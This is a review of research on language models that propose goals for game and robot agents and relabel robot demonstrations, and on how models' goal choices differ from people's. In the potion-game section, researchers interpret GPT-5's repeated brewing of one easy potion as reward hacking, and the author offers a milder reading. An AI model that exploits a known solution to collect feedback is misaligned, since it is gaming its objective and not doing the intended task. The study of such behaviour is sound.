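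Voyager builds a library of readable programs and does not train any network weights, including GPT-4's, so reward cannot train a proxy into them as it did in CoinRun. Its success in new worlds is therefore not evidence that practice on varied goals removes proxies from a trained policy. Voyager can show which goals a model proposes over a long run and how the success checker's errors affect what the agent keeps.

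A stored program can still contain a shortcut. For example, Wang and colleagues print a program that crafts a stone shovel and mines acacia logs when it needs more wood. It would presumably get stuck in a forest with no acacia trees. Anyone who reads the program can see this shortcut, unlike a proxy in a trained network.

Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager in a new world, with an empty inventory and four tasks it had not seen, such as making a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts, taking about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed about 26 to 36 rounds. Most of Voyager's ability to handle new tasks therefore came from GPT-4, and the library mainly made it faster.

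### Minecraft with altered rules

GPT-4's training data contain a lot of writing about Minecraft, including the usual order in which players obtain tools. In the ordinary game, it is hard to tell whether a goal proposer is reproducing this order from its training data or deriving it from the agent's progress, but changing the game's rules makes it possible to tell.

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) changed the crafting recipes and ran Voyager with a newer version of GPT-4. The table shows the average number of steps to reach each level, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Each run ended after 200 steps.

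| Level reached | Ordinary recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3 of 3) | 95 (2 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3 of 3) | 152 (2 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3 of 3) | Never (0 of 3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2 of 3) | Never (0 of 3) |

Voyager took about twelve times as long to make a wooden tool. Three simpler agents that used the same language model slowed down much less, from 49–60 steps to 76–91, so Voyager lost its entire advantage over them. Yu and Lu's agent, ADAM, went from 23 steps to 28. ADAM learns what each action requires by removing one item at a time from the inventory and checking whether the action still works.

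These figures probably exaggerate Voyager's dependence on memory. Yu and Lu kept its original error messages, which tell the agent which ingredients it lacks, and they acknowledge that the messages may not have matched the new recipes. Misleading messages may therefore have contributed to Voyager's failures. The experiment also doesn't isolate the choice of goals. When Yu and Lu added the target items to Voyager's list of tasks, it did no better (108 steps for a wooden tool). With only three runs per condition, this weakly suggests that Voyager had more trouble carrying out the goals than naming them.

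Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, did something similar in Crafter. They changed the terrain, the survival rules, or the dependencies between tasks, so that mining stone might yield diamonds and building a table might require them. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), which tests a later agent in the same worlds, gives the example of trees that drop iron. One agent Tang and colleagues tested was a simplified relative of Voyager, with a GPT-4 task proposer and a library of successful plans. Its reward, roughly the number of achievements unlocked, was 8.0 in ordinary Crafter, 9.5 with altered terrain and 7.9 with altered survival rules, but only 1.5 with altered dependencies.

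The score of an agent that had no library and reasoned one step at a time fell only from 7.7 to 5.0 in the world with altered dependencies. Tang and colleagues suggest that planning several steps ahead made the library agent less adaptable, and that storing only successful plans made it harder to work out the real rules. When they had the agent write down rules it had inferred from experience, its score rose to 5.6. However, the results depend heavily on the world. In one where both terrain and dependencies had changed, the library agent scored 5.5, well above its score when only the dependencies had changed.

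Telling the agent the rules did not fully solve the problem either. In a world with altered survival rules and dependencies, the step-by-step agent scored 1.5 without the rules and 4.9 with them. In ordinary Crafter, it scored 7.9 with the rules. Du and colleagues proposed adding knowledge to the prompt as one remedy for ELLM, but this seems to work less well when the knowledge contradicts what the model learned in training.

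Another remedy is to correct the language model's errors without relying on the model itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, found that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, omitted and invented entries when listing required items, and often repeated the same errors after being told that a plan had failed. Their system, XENON, uses the model's list only as a first draft. When every available action for an item keeps failing, XENON discards that item's requirements and tries those of similar items that the agent has already obtained. If an item, such as a "copper sword", remains out of reach after many revisions, XENON flags it as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the requirements of other items. Lee and colleagues report that XENON also handles altered rules. But the procedure corrects beliefs about items already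 on the list and does not add goals that are missing from it.

Researchers have also changed the names but kept the rules in games other than Minecraft. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), recent models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe about as well as the original, and often recognised the game from its rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that models predicted game states fairly well across 35 games with renamed symbols. Accuracy fell least when the new names were random strings and most when they were ordinary words whose meanings clashed with the rules.

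Invented names can also mislead a model. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of whether agents can discover tools, made-up words such as "varmkey" led a Claude Opus model to invent a fantasy game, with objects and victory messages that did not exist. Renaming is a weaker test of memory than changing the rules, because a model may still recognize what was renamed, or the new names may mislead it into failing. *MineExplorer* (2026) instead sorts Minecraft tasks by whether they depend on the game's peculiar rules or on general knowledge of the world, so researchers can control for remembered recipes without altering the game.

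### OMNI-EPIC and its successors

OMNI and Voyager can only propose goals within a world that someone else has built. If the red cup always stands on the left, they can move it only by having the agent do so. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by having a language model write the environment as well.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed, starting from three examples. It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and prompts a language model to propose a new task that is learnable and interesting. A second model call turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code defines the scene, how its parts move, the reward, when an attempt ends, and what counts as success. OMNI-EPIC then prompts a model to judge whether the new task is interestingly different from the closest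 tasks in the archive. If it isn't, OMNI-EPIC discards it before training. Otherwise, an agent trains on it. If the agent fails, the language model can modify the environment, for example by removing some obstacles. If the agent is still failing after a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

Control over the environment makes it much easier to produce distinguishing tasks. Faldor and colleagues describe two tasks that could share a scene with a ball and a moving target. In one, the agent must hit the target with the ball, and in the other, it must steer the ball around the target. A single policy trained on both would have to use the instruction. However, OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar one. Each agent can ignore the wording of its goal because that goal never changes during training.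 Faldor and colleagues say they offer no evidence of generalisation across tasks, and suggest training a single policy on all the environments as future work.

The comparison with archived tasks could also remove useful variations. Faldor and colleagues give kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of environments that are learnable but not meaningful. Yet moving the goal would show whether an agent had learned to kick towards a fixed spot rather than into the goal. In practice the filter was fairly lenient. In one run with real training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected only one task. In a longer run without training, OMNI-EPIC kept several versions of a task in which the robot retrieves an object, set outdoors, in connected rooms, and on two levels joined by a ramp. It is unclear whether it would keep two versions that differ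 only in the object's position.

Faldor and colleagues measured breadth by converting each task's description and code into a vector, reducing the vectors to two dimensions, and counting how many cells of a grid the tasks occupied. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than a version without the archive and a version without the request for interesting tasks. This is better evidence of widening than a count of tasks learned, because near-duplicates fall into the same cell. But the grid covers only the range of tasks that the three versions produced, so missing a kind of task outside that range doesn't lower any version's score.

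Their other measure counts new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. This count rose throughout the runs. Because the last criterion closely resembles OMNI-EPIC's own filter, the measure inherently favors OMNI-EPIC over the version without the filter.

Later work continues to tie the environment to the agent's current abilities. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) and *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) both pursue generated curricula, the second for navigation agents, with environments that depend on the current policy. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses language models that accept images to inspect what the agents do. It also points out that OMNI-EPIC cannot be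 used with simulators that do not properly separate physics from environment design.

Looking at an agent's behaviour could reveal things that its success rate doesn't show, such as whether an agent that missed a displaced coin got stuck or ran straight past it. But the generator must first produce a level with a displaced coin, and an agent's success on all the original levels does little to prompt that.

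## What can relabelling recorded behaviour add, and what is out of its reach?

The goal proposers described so far choose a task before the agent attempts it. In hindsight relabelling, a model instead writes new goals for behaviour that someone has already recorded. This appeals to roboticists because recording a new demonstration takes up a person and a robot, while relabelling an old one takes few resources.

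*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested DIAL, an early system of this kind, on a robot arm in an office kitchen. Human operators had steered the arm through 80,000 demonstrations, each in response to one of 551 fixed commands. Most commands name an object and an action ("pick water bottle") but don't describe the object's location or appearance.

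### How DIAL labels a demonstration

DIAL begins with a small set of human labels. For each of 2,800 demonstrations, two crowd workers saw the first and last images and each wrote an instruction that would take a robot from one to the other, which gave 5,600 labelled examples. Xiao and colleagues used these to fine-tune CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. A small added network merges the vectors of the first and last images into one vector for the whole demonstration. Training moves this vector closer to the vector of the matching instruction and further from those of the other instructions in the batch.

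DIAL then assembled 18,719 candidate labels, about half written by the crowd workers and half by the language model GPT-3. It deliberately prompted GPT-3 to invent details, so "pick up the orange" might become "retrieve the orange from the sink" even if the scene had no sink. CLIP was supposed to remove the false labels.

For each demonstration, CLIP compares the images with every candidate. Write s for the vector of the demonstration and d(ℓ, s) for the cosine similarity between s and the vector of candidate ℓ. The probability assigned to ℓ is

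P(ℓ | s) = exp(d(ℓ, s)/α) / Σ exp(d(ℓ′, s)/α),

where the sum runs over all the candidates ℓ′. The constant α controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the best matches. DIAL then selects labels in one of two ways. *Top-k* selection keeps the k most probable candidates. *Min-p* selection keeps every candidate with a probability of at least p, which means at most 1/p labels and sometimes none.

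One demonstration in the paper was recorded under the command "place green can in white bowl". CLIP's top-ranked label correctly adds that the bowl is at the left side of the table. The third label, with a probability of 0.12, wrongly puts the can close to a water bottle, and lower-ranked labels call the can silver or blue. With p = 0.2, DIAL keeps only the first label, while with k = 3 it also keeps the incorrect third label.

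Finally, Xiao and colleagues trained a policy by *behaviour cloning*, which means adjusting it to predict the operator's action from the camera images and the instruction. The policy receives no reward and does not practise further. Each new label adds a copy of a demonstration with the same images and actions but a different instruction.

### What the new labels improved

The team tested the robot on 60 instructions that were not in the training data. Each policy made 80 attempts. The policy in the first row of the table was trained on the original commands and the crowd workers' labels. The other policies were trained on the same data plus additional labels.

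| Additional labels | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 60.0% | 15.4% | 42.5% |
| DIAL | 68.0% | 66.7% | 30.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3, without the images | 28.0% | 46.7% | 23.1% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for single words | 28.0% | 46.7% | 7.7% | 27.5% |

Most of DIAL's gain came from spatial instructions such as "pick the leftmost chip bag". The semantic group contains tasks unlike the original commands, such as moving a bag away from other objects when operators had only moved objects towards each other. DIAL raised the number of successes in that group from two to four. Xiao and colleagues say that DIAL sometimes fails when a task may need new motor skills.

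The test instructions were also "new" only in a fairly weak sense. The team removed only those that exactly matched a training label, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so a policy could have trained on "pick up the can on the left" before its test on "pick can which is on the left of the table". The result shows that the robot can apply a spatial description in new wording, which the policies trained without DIAL's labels did much less reliably.

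Labels written without looking at the images lowered the policy's success. GPT-3 may describe a can on the left when the operator picked one on the right, so the policy learns from a false description. Even the synonyms lowered success, perhaps because some were strange, such as "half dome" and "chalice" for "bowl".

DIAL's own labels were far from perfect, and adding more of them made them less accurate. Human raters checked labels for 50 demonstrations:

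| Selection rule | Relabelled demonstrations | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| k = 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| k = 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| p = 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| p = 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| p = 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

At k = 10, the policy did worse than with no extra labels. The best policy used fewer than 40,000 relabelled demonstrations, nearly a third of which had a wrong label. The strictest rule gave more accurate labels but slightly lower success, though the difference was only three attempts out of 80.

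The labels also followed the crowd workers' vocabulary. CLIP used only 3,675 of the 18,719 candidate instructions, and crowd workers had written 86.3% of the ones it used. GPT-3 supplied half of the candidates but few of the labels, possibly because the team had fine-tuned CLIP only on human descriptions. The 86.3% includes any instructions that both a person and GPT-3 wrote.

### The red can on the left

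The problem of the red cup that always stands on the left also arises with recorded data. Suppose an operator picks up a red can in a thousand demonstrations, and it is always on the left, with another can on the right. "Pick the red can" and "pick the left can" both correctly describe every demonstration, and a perfect labelling model could attach both. But a policy that responds to "red can" by picking the can on the left has the same training loss as one that picks by colour, whichever true labels the model adds, including "pick the red can on the left".

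Demonstrations with other objects help only indirectly. If blue cans appear on both sides, the policy can learn that "blue" is a colour and "left" is a place. It might then treat "red" as a colour by analogy, or because a vision-language model had already linked the word to the colour before any robot training. Neither is guaranteed, since most of the policies that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested by swapping objects still reached for the old location, even though they were built on pretrained models.

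DIAL's spatial labels worked because the recordings already contained the differences that the labels described. Some kitchen scenes had several identical cans in a row, and under the command "pick coke can", one operator might take the left can and another the right. DIAL's labels described which can was taken, and the policy trained on them learned to pick the left, middle or right can on request. Policies trained without these labels ignored which can the instruction specified, and either repeated the same motion or chose a can at random.

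Hindsight relabelling changes the descriptions of recorded behaviour but not the recorded scenes and actions. It can therefore add a distinction missing from the descriptions only if the recordings already contain it.

Real robot data contain confounds much like the red can. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first instruction because it had linked the task to the camera position.

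Their analysis explains why large collections are prone to this. Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and v one that does not, such as the viewpoint. Suppose that two equally large collections have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each. The normalized mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

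Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within the two collections. With two equally likely positions and two viewpoints in each collection, C is 4 bits and the result is 0.5. With sixteen of each, C is 16 bits and the result falls to 0.2. The link between viewpoint and position becomes relatively weaker, but it does not disappear, since one look at the viewpoint still reveals which collection the scene came from, and so which positions are possible. Removing the link requires overlap, for example by filming the same positions from both viewpoints. New instructions for the old recordings cannot provide that.

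### Relabelling with newer models

Newer models have removed some of DIAL's restrictions. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning or a fixed list of candidates. The model breaks a demonstration's instruction into steps, uses the video to find where each step begins and ends, then rewrites each step with details from the scene. "Pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". DIAL used only the first and last images, so it could not describe what happened in between. Relabelling turned 82 combinations of scene and instruction from simulated tasks into 146 shorter tasks. These are useful pieces of behaviour, but relabelling does not change where the objects were in the recordings.

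Relabelling can do more when the agent is still acting. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels a robot's failures while it trains. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same instruction, and if all of them fail, it has nothing to learn from. A vision-language model therefore watches one failed attempt, writes an instruction for what the robot did, and scores every attempt in the group against that instruction. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there, the attempt becomes a success at "put the tape in the bowl".

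On a real robot arm that started with no successes at the container task, this method reached a 56% success rate after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same algorithm without relabelling. The labels had to be paired with the right behaviour. In a simulated microwave-closing task, shuffling the new instructions among groups of attempts reduced success from 94% to 0%.

This robot initially tended to grasp the tape whatever the instruction. Relabelling rewards that behaviour under instructions about tape, while the robot still gets no reward for it under the original instruction. The new attempts therefore contain information that a fixed set of successful demonstrations would not. But Xu and colleagues note that their method can only use behaviour that the robot produces, and a repetitive robot leaves the labelling model with few different behaviours to label. The labelling model also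 tends to name a task even when the arm has only moved by accident. The team let it answer "Nothing" when writing instructions and "unsure" when scoring them, and removing either option slowed learning.

### Counterfactual labels in CAST

Hindsight labels describe what a robot did, which was often only one thing in a given scene, so a robot trained on them can learn to ignore the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on feasible new instructions in familiar simulated scenes. The policy π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. When the researchers removed the original object from one set of scenes, average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%.

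Counterfactual labels are meant to break this link between scene and task. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate them, mainly for wheeled robots that navigate by camera. The recordings had no instructions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote hindsight labels. A simple program also divided each recording into short segments and gave each a basic command: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.

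At each boundary between segments, Gemini receives the camera image and what the robot did next, and proposes an alternative. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, Gemini might propose turning left towards a door, with "turn left" as the matching basic command. A separate policy, trained on the real recordings to follow basic commands, then generates eight steps of movement. CAST attaches these to the recording as an alternative ending. The final policy trains on several endings for the same image, each with its own instruction.

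Glossop and colleagues justify the design with a lower bound on how much the action a depends on the instruction ℓ in a given scene o. If c is the basic command that describes the action, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

The first term on the right-hand side is larger when the training data contain more kinds of movement from the same scene. The second is zero when the instruction always determines the command. At a junction where every recorded robot turned right, the right-hand side is zero. If CAST adds a left turn and a straight path, and all three movements are equally common, the right-hand side rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A policy must then use the instruction to predict the movement.

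The bound concerns whether the policy uses the instruction, and gives little information about how the policy interprets the words. The policy that generates the movement receives only "turn left" and the image, so the ending for "turn left towards the door" would look the same if Gemini had named a plant beside the door instead. The policy trained on these labels can still learn about doors from many scenes where the doors are in different directions. But if doors were always on the left, it could not learn the difference between "door" and "left" from these labels.

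If a scene has a red can on the left and a blue can on the right, CAST could add the instruction "pick the blue can" with actions that reach to the right. The robot could then no longer ignore its instruction. But it could still learn that "red" means left and "blue" means right, because CAST generates no new images and the cans stay where they were.

### How well the counterfactual labels worked

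Eleven people checked 440 labels in total. A label counted as correct only if it named objects that were there and correctly described the robot's movement and its relation to those objects. About 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones met this standard. Gemini was good at naming objects but poor at relating the robot's movement to them. One hindsight label described the robot as following a path it had left. A typical error in counterfactual labels was an ending that would probably have led to a collision.

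The team then tested 27 navigation instructions on a real robot, with five attempts each. They compared CAST with an otherwise identical policy trained on the hindsight labels alone. Glossop and colleagues summarize the gain as 27%, but the counts they print for each task give a larger difference:

| Kind of instruction | Hindsight labels only | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
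| Keep moving along something | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move relative to something | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| All | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |

The third group gained least, and two tasks in it got much worse. The policy without counterfactual labels succeeded in all ten attempts at moving to the left and to the right of a pillar, while CAST's policy succeeded in two. These tasks depend on how a movement relates to an object, and the labels were weakest at describing that relation. Label errors may therefore have caused the decline, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the team did not train a policy on corrected labels.

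Adding the counterfactual labels helped more than their errors hurt. The policy could still avoid collisions, even though some of the generated endings would have caused them. One reason may be that training averages over many labels, so occasional mistakes matter less. When a vision-language model instead chose basic commands while the robot was moving, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 attempts.

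The lack of new images may also have hurt the policy's performance. In a separate test, the success rate of CAST's policy fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot in the morning, and from 63% to 43% at night. The robot often avoided the person but then failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been too slow, or that it lacked training images from places off the recorded path.

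CAST was also applied to a robot arm. With only the relevant objects on the table, the policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, and the one trained without them in 32. When other objects were present, the counts for the individual tasks add up to 32 successes with the labels and 19 without. This would fit if counterfactual labels mainly teach the robot to use the instruction, since it can often infer the task from an uncluttered scene. Without the labels, the arm put a mushroom on a plate in eight of ten attempts but never put it in a pot or on a cloth. With them, it succeeded eight times with the pot, four with the plate and twice with the cloth.

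### Which alternatives the model proposes

The value of CAST's labels depends on which instructions Gemini generates. For the robot arm, the prompt includes suggestions to use a different object, place an object differently, or move relative to a different object, and it specifies short instructions in the style of the existing ones. These directions favour ordinary household requests, which are probably what most users want. The prompt doesn't tell Gemini to generate instructions that would expose a proxy.

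Gemini would also have trouble finding one, because it sees only one recording at a time. One image of a red can on the left doesn't show that the red can is on the left in all the others. To notice that, a model would need statistics for the whole dataset. Glossop and colleagues measured whether the proposed labels were correct, but not which kinds of alternative Gemini rarely proposes.

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence in *CounterAlign* by taking counterfactual instructions from the dataset itself. They object that CAST's approach requires expensive labelling and inherits the weak spatial reasoning of vision-language models. CounterAlign keeps a demonstration's images and actions but replaces its instruction with one from another demonstration, then uses the mismatched result as an example of what not to do.

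A replacement instruction might also fit the recorded behaviour, so CounterAlign measures how closely the current images and actions resemble any recorded example of that instruction. If the resemblance is very low, the mismatch is too obvious for a model to learn much from it. If it is very high, the instruction may be a valid description. CounterAlign uses the cases in between to train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether an instruction and an action belong together. A second discriminator distinguishes the operators' actions from the policy's own, and CounterAlign combines the two outputs into a score that serves as the reward. The policy then learns from the existing recordings by reinforcement learning, giving more weight to actions that score higher.

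Kondoh and colleagues started from π0.5 and tested the result on LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar simulated tasks. These are averages over its four parts:

| Change to the task | π0.5, imitation only | Reinforcement learning without relabelling | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | 26.8% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| A different task | 24.8% | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 86.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
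| Reworded instruction | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

CounterAlign improved results in both conditions that require new actions. Relabelling accounts for about 10 of the 16 points gained on different tasks, but only about 3 of the 14 gained on new positions. Each figure comes from a few hundred attempts, so the 3-point gain could be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense because relabelling varies the instructions and leaves the objects in place.

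The red can example also shows a weakness in the filter. If the dataset contains both "pick the red can" and "pick the left can", with similar scenes and movements, CounterAlign would rate the two as very similar and leave the pair out of its negative examples. It would even use the swapped instruction as a near match when training the part of the system that estimates future reward. This is reasonable, since both instructions fit the recording, but it reinforces the idea that they mean the same thing.

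Amplifying the instruction's influence does not solve the problem either. Fang and colleagues compute the robot's action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference. The version that uses a separately trained vision-only policy raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%. But if a policy has learned that "red can" means the left side, exaggerating the effect of those words would only strengthen its movement to the left.

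### Moving the can

The direct remedy is to record demonstrations of the same instruction in different scenes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm, training each policy on 400 demonstrations. One policy saw a single layout. Another saw four layouts, in which the same instruction required the arm to reach to different places. In positions that neither had encountered, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the second in 30. A third policy, which trained on matching demonstrations from different layouts in the same update, succeeded in 35. Since the number of demonstrations was fixed, the large gain from the first policy to the second came from varying the layout.

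Moving objects helps only if the change is clear in the robot's camera image. In simulation, Chen and colleagues first created new scenes by mirroring the old ones from front to back. The required action changed, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks dropped from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy now had two different actions for nearly the same view. Mirroring from left to right instead, or shifting the objects as well, fixed this.

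The benefit was limited to what the new scenes varied. In one group of tasks, the robot had to put a bowl in various places. After training with the altered scenes, it took the bowl to the old destination in only 3 of 30 attempts, instead of 29, when the instruction named a new one. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, it still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that part of the training data was about the bowl, so the policy had never needed to use the object's name to choose what to pick up.

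## Do language models choose the goals that people would choose?

OMNI relies on the idea that a language model has learned what people find interesting from its training text. In OMNI's tests, however, the model mostly applied examples that researchers had written into the prompt. Two later studies gave people and models the same request and compared the goals each proposed.

### Passing the time in a room

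Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room with a set of everyday objects. Each person invented at least three tasks, each with a set-up, a goal and a scoring system. Some people saw a list of 32 objects, and others saw the list without the seven most entertaining ones, such as the dice and the basketball. Each list also included either a person or a mannequin, so that the researchers could see how often company led to shared activities.

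The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same request in two forms. One prompt contained only the instructions, and the other also described one participant's values and thinking style, taken from that person's questionnaires. They then used software to sort all 1,718 tasks by topic.

| Kind of task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and relaxation | 32% | 3% | 5% |
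| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For several players, when the list included a person | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When the prompt included a profile, 74% of the tasks GPT-4o proposed were mental or artistic. People suggested pillow fights and guessing games. They also found uses for hangers and a treadmill, which almost never appeared in GPT-4o's tasks.

A separate group of 75 people rated tasks without knowing where they came from. They judged GPT-4o's tasks more mentally demanding, more novel and more fun than the participants' tasks. They also judged them less physically demanding, with less use of the arms and lower body. The difference in fun was the weakest, and the study's design may have contributed to it. Raters saw every task the participants wrote but only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile, so if people's later ideas were worse, including them would have lowered the ratings for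 the participants' tasks.

Participants who placed more value on openness to change invented tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. Giving GPT-4o the same information about values did not make its mix of tasks resemble people's, and its share of tasks for several players fell slightly. GPT-4o might still be able to propose chores or games for two if asked directly, but the researchers did not test this. Lu and colleagues suggest two causes for the difference: GPT-4o has no bodily experience, and its training rewarded answers that raters found engaging. Their experiment cannot determine how much each contributes.

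### Six potions

Choices are easier to compare when everyone picks from the same list of goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by choosing ingredients in the right order. Each potion has a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients that never changes. After 12 practice attempts at assigned potions, the player makes 144 attempts at potions they choose. A surprise test then assigns each potion four times.

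The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. The models played a text version of the game. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The people had no advance notice of the test and received no extra reward for learning recipes.

The main measure is *goal entropy*, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of free choices that went to potion i. It is 0 if a player always picks the same potion and reaches its maximum, ln 6 ≈ 1.79, if the player picks all six equally often. These are the averages:

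| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Choices of a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Same potion as on the previous attempt | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Success during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success at the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

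An entropy of 1.67 corresponds to an even split among about five potions, and one of 0.12 to little more than a single potion. GPT-5 typically found the recipe for an easy potion and brewed it repeatedly, so it succeeded in 87% of its free attempts but only 22% of the test. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knew exactly one of the six recipes would score. People failed more of their free attempts because they kept trying potions they had not yet worked out, but they knew far more recipes at the end.

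Molinaro and colleagues see GPT-5's pattern as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. A milder reading is also possible, because the prompt asks which potion the model would like to create and explains that a correct recipe fills the flask, but doesn't ask the model to learn every recipe or vary its choices. People weren't rewarded for doing so either, and most explored anyway, so the experiment does show a difference in default behaviour. But goal proposers seldom rely on default behaviour. For example, ELLM deletes goals that the agent has already achieved in the episode, and Voyager's prompt asks for diverse discoveries.

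In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's most frequent choice was the potion at the top of the list. Most runs consisted almost entirely of one potion, easy or hard, so its average share of two-ingredient potions, 62%, is misleadingly close to people's. The median was 100%. The study counts this as a preference for easy potions, but a habit of taking the first item could produce the same figures if the list usually began with an easy one. In the sample prompt, four of the six potions take two ingredients. Claude also kept choosing its potion even though it failed to brew it in 93% of attempts. Designers who let a model pick goals from a list could shuffle the list before each choice, so that a model with this habit would not keep choosing the same goal.

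Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were much closer to people's. Its preference for easy potions and its rate of repetition did not differ significantly from theirs, and it sometimes worked through the potions in regular cycles, as people did. However, the resemblance depended partly on the story. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same structure, the entropy of Gemini's choices fell from 1.51 to 1.02. The lower value is equivalent to an even split among fewer than three goals.

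How people searched for recipes also bears on how systems such as OMNI measure progress. Participants tested possible recipes in a systematic order about 13 times each on average, compared with fewer than four times for every model. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), which first collected the human data, proposed that people choose goals partly by *latent* learning progress, which they can estimate before their results improve. For example, a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes. Someone who has ruled out six is closer to success, but their success rate is still zero, so OMNI's formula would register no progress.

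### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

Molinaro and colleagues tried two ways of making the models choose more like people. In one, they prompted the model to reason step by step, in at most 100 words, before each choice. In the other, they prompted it to act as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. The table shows the resulting goal entropy.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
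|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| With a student persona | 1.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Reasoning broadened the choices of Gemini and Qwen but narrowed those of GPT-5, which then succeeded in 99% of its free attempts but still only 32% of the test. With reasoning, Gemini also varied its choices more than people did on some measures. For example, it repeated its previous potion only 30% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The persona had little effect on entropy, but it made Gemini cycle through the potions about five times as often as people did.

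GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort, so these results may not apply to the same model when it reasons for longer. The closest check uses GPT-5.4 at medium effort, playing through a website that matched the human version. It still chose a narrow set of goals by default, with an entropy of 0.30 and two-ingredient potions 93% of the time, and it often repeated a choice whether or not it had succeeded. Operating the website may have caused some of its failures. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the study, so the potion results do not extend to the models of late 2026.

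### Rating goals and choosing them

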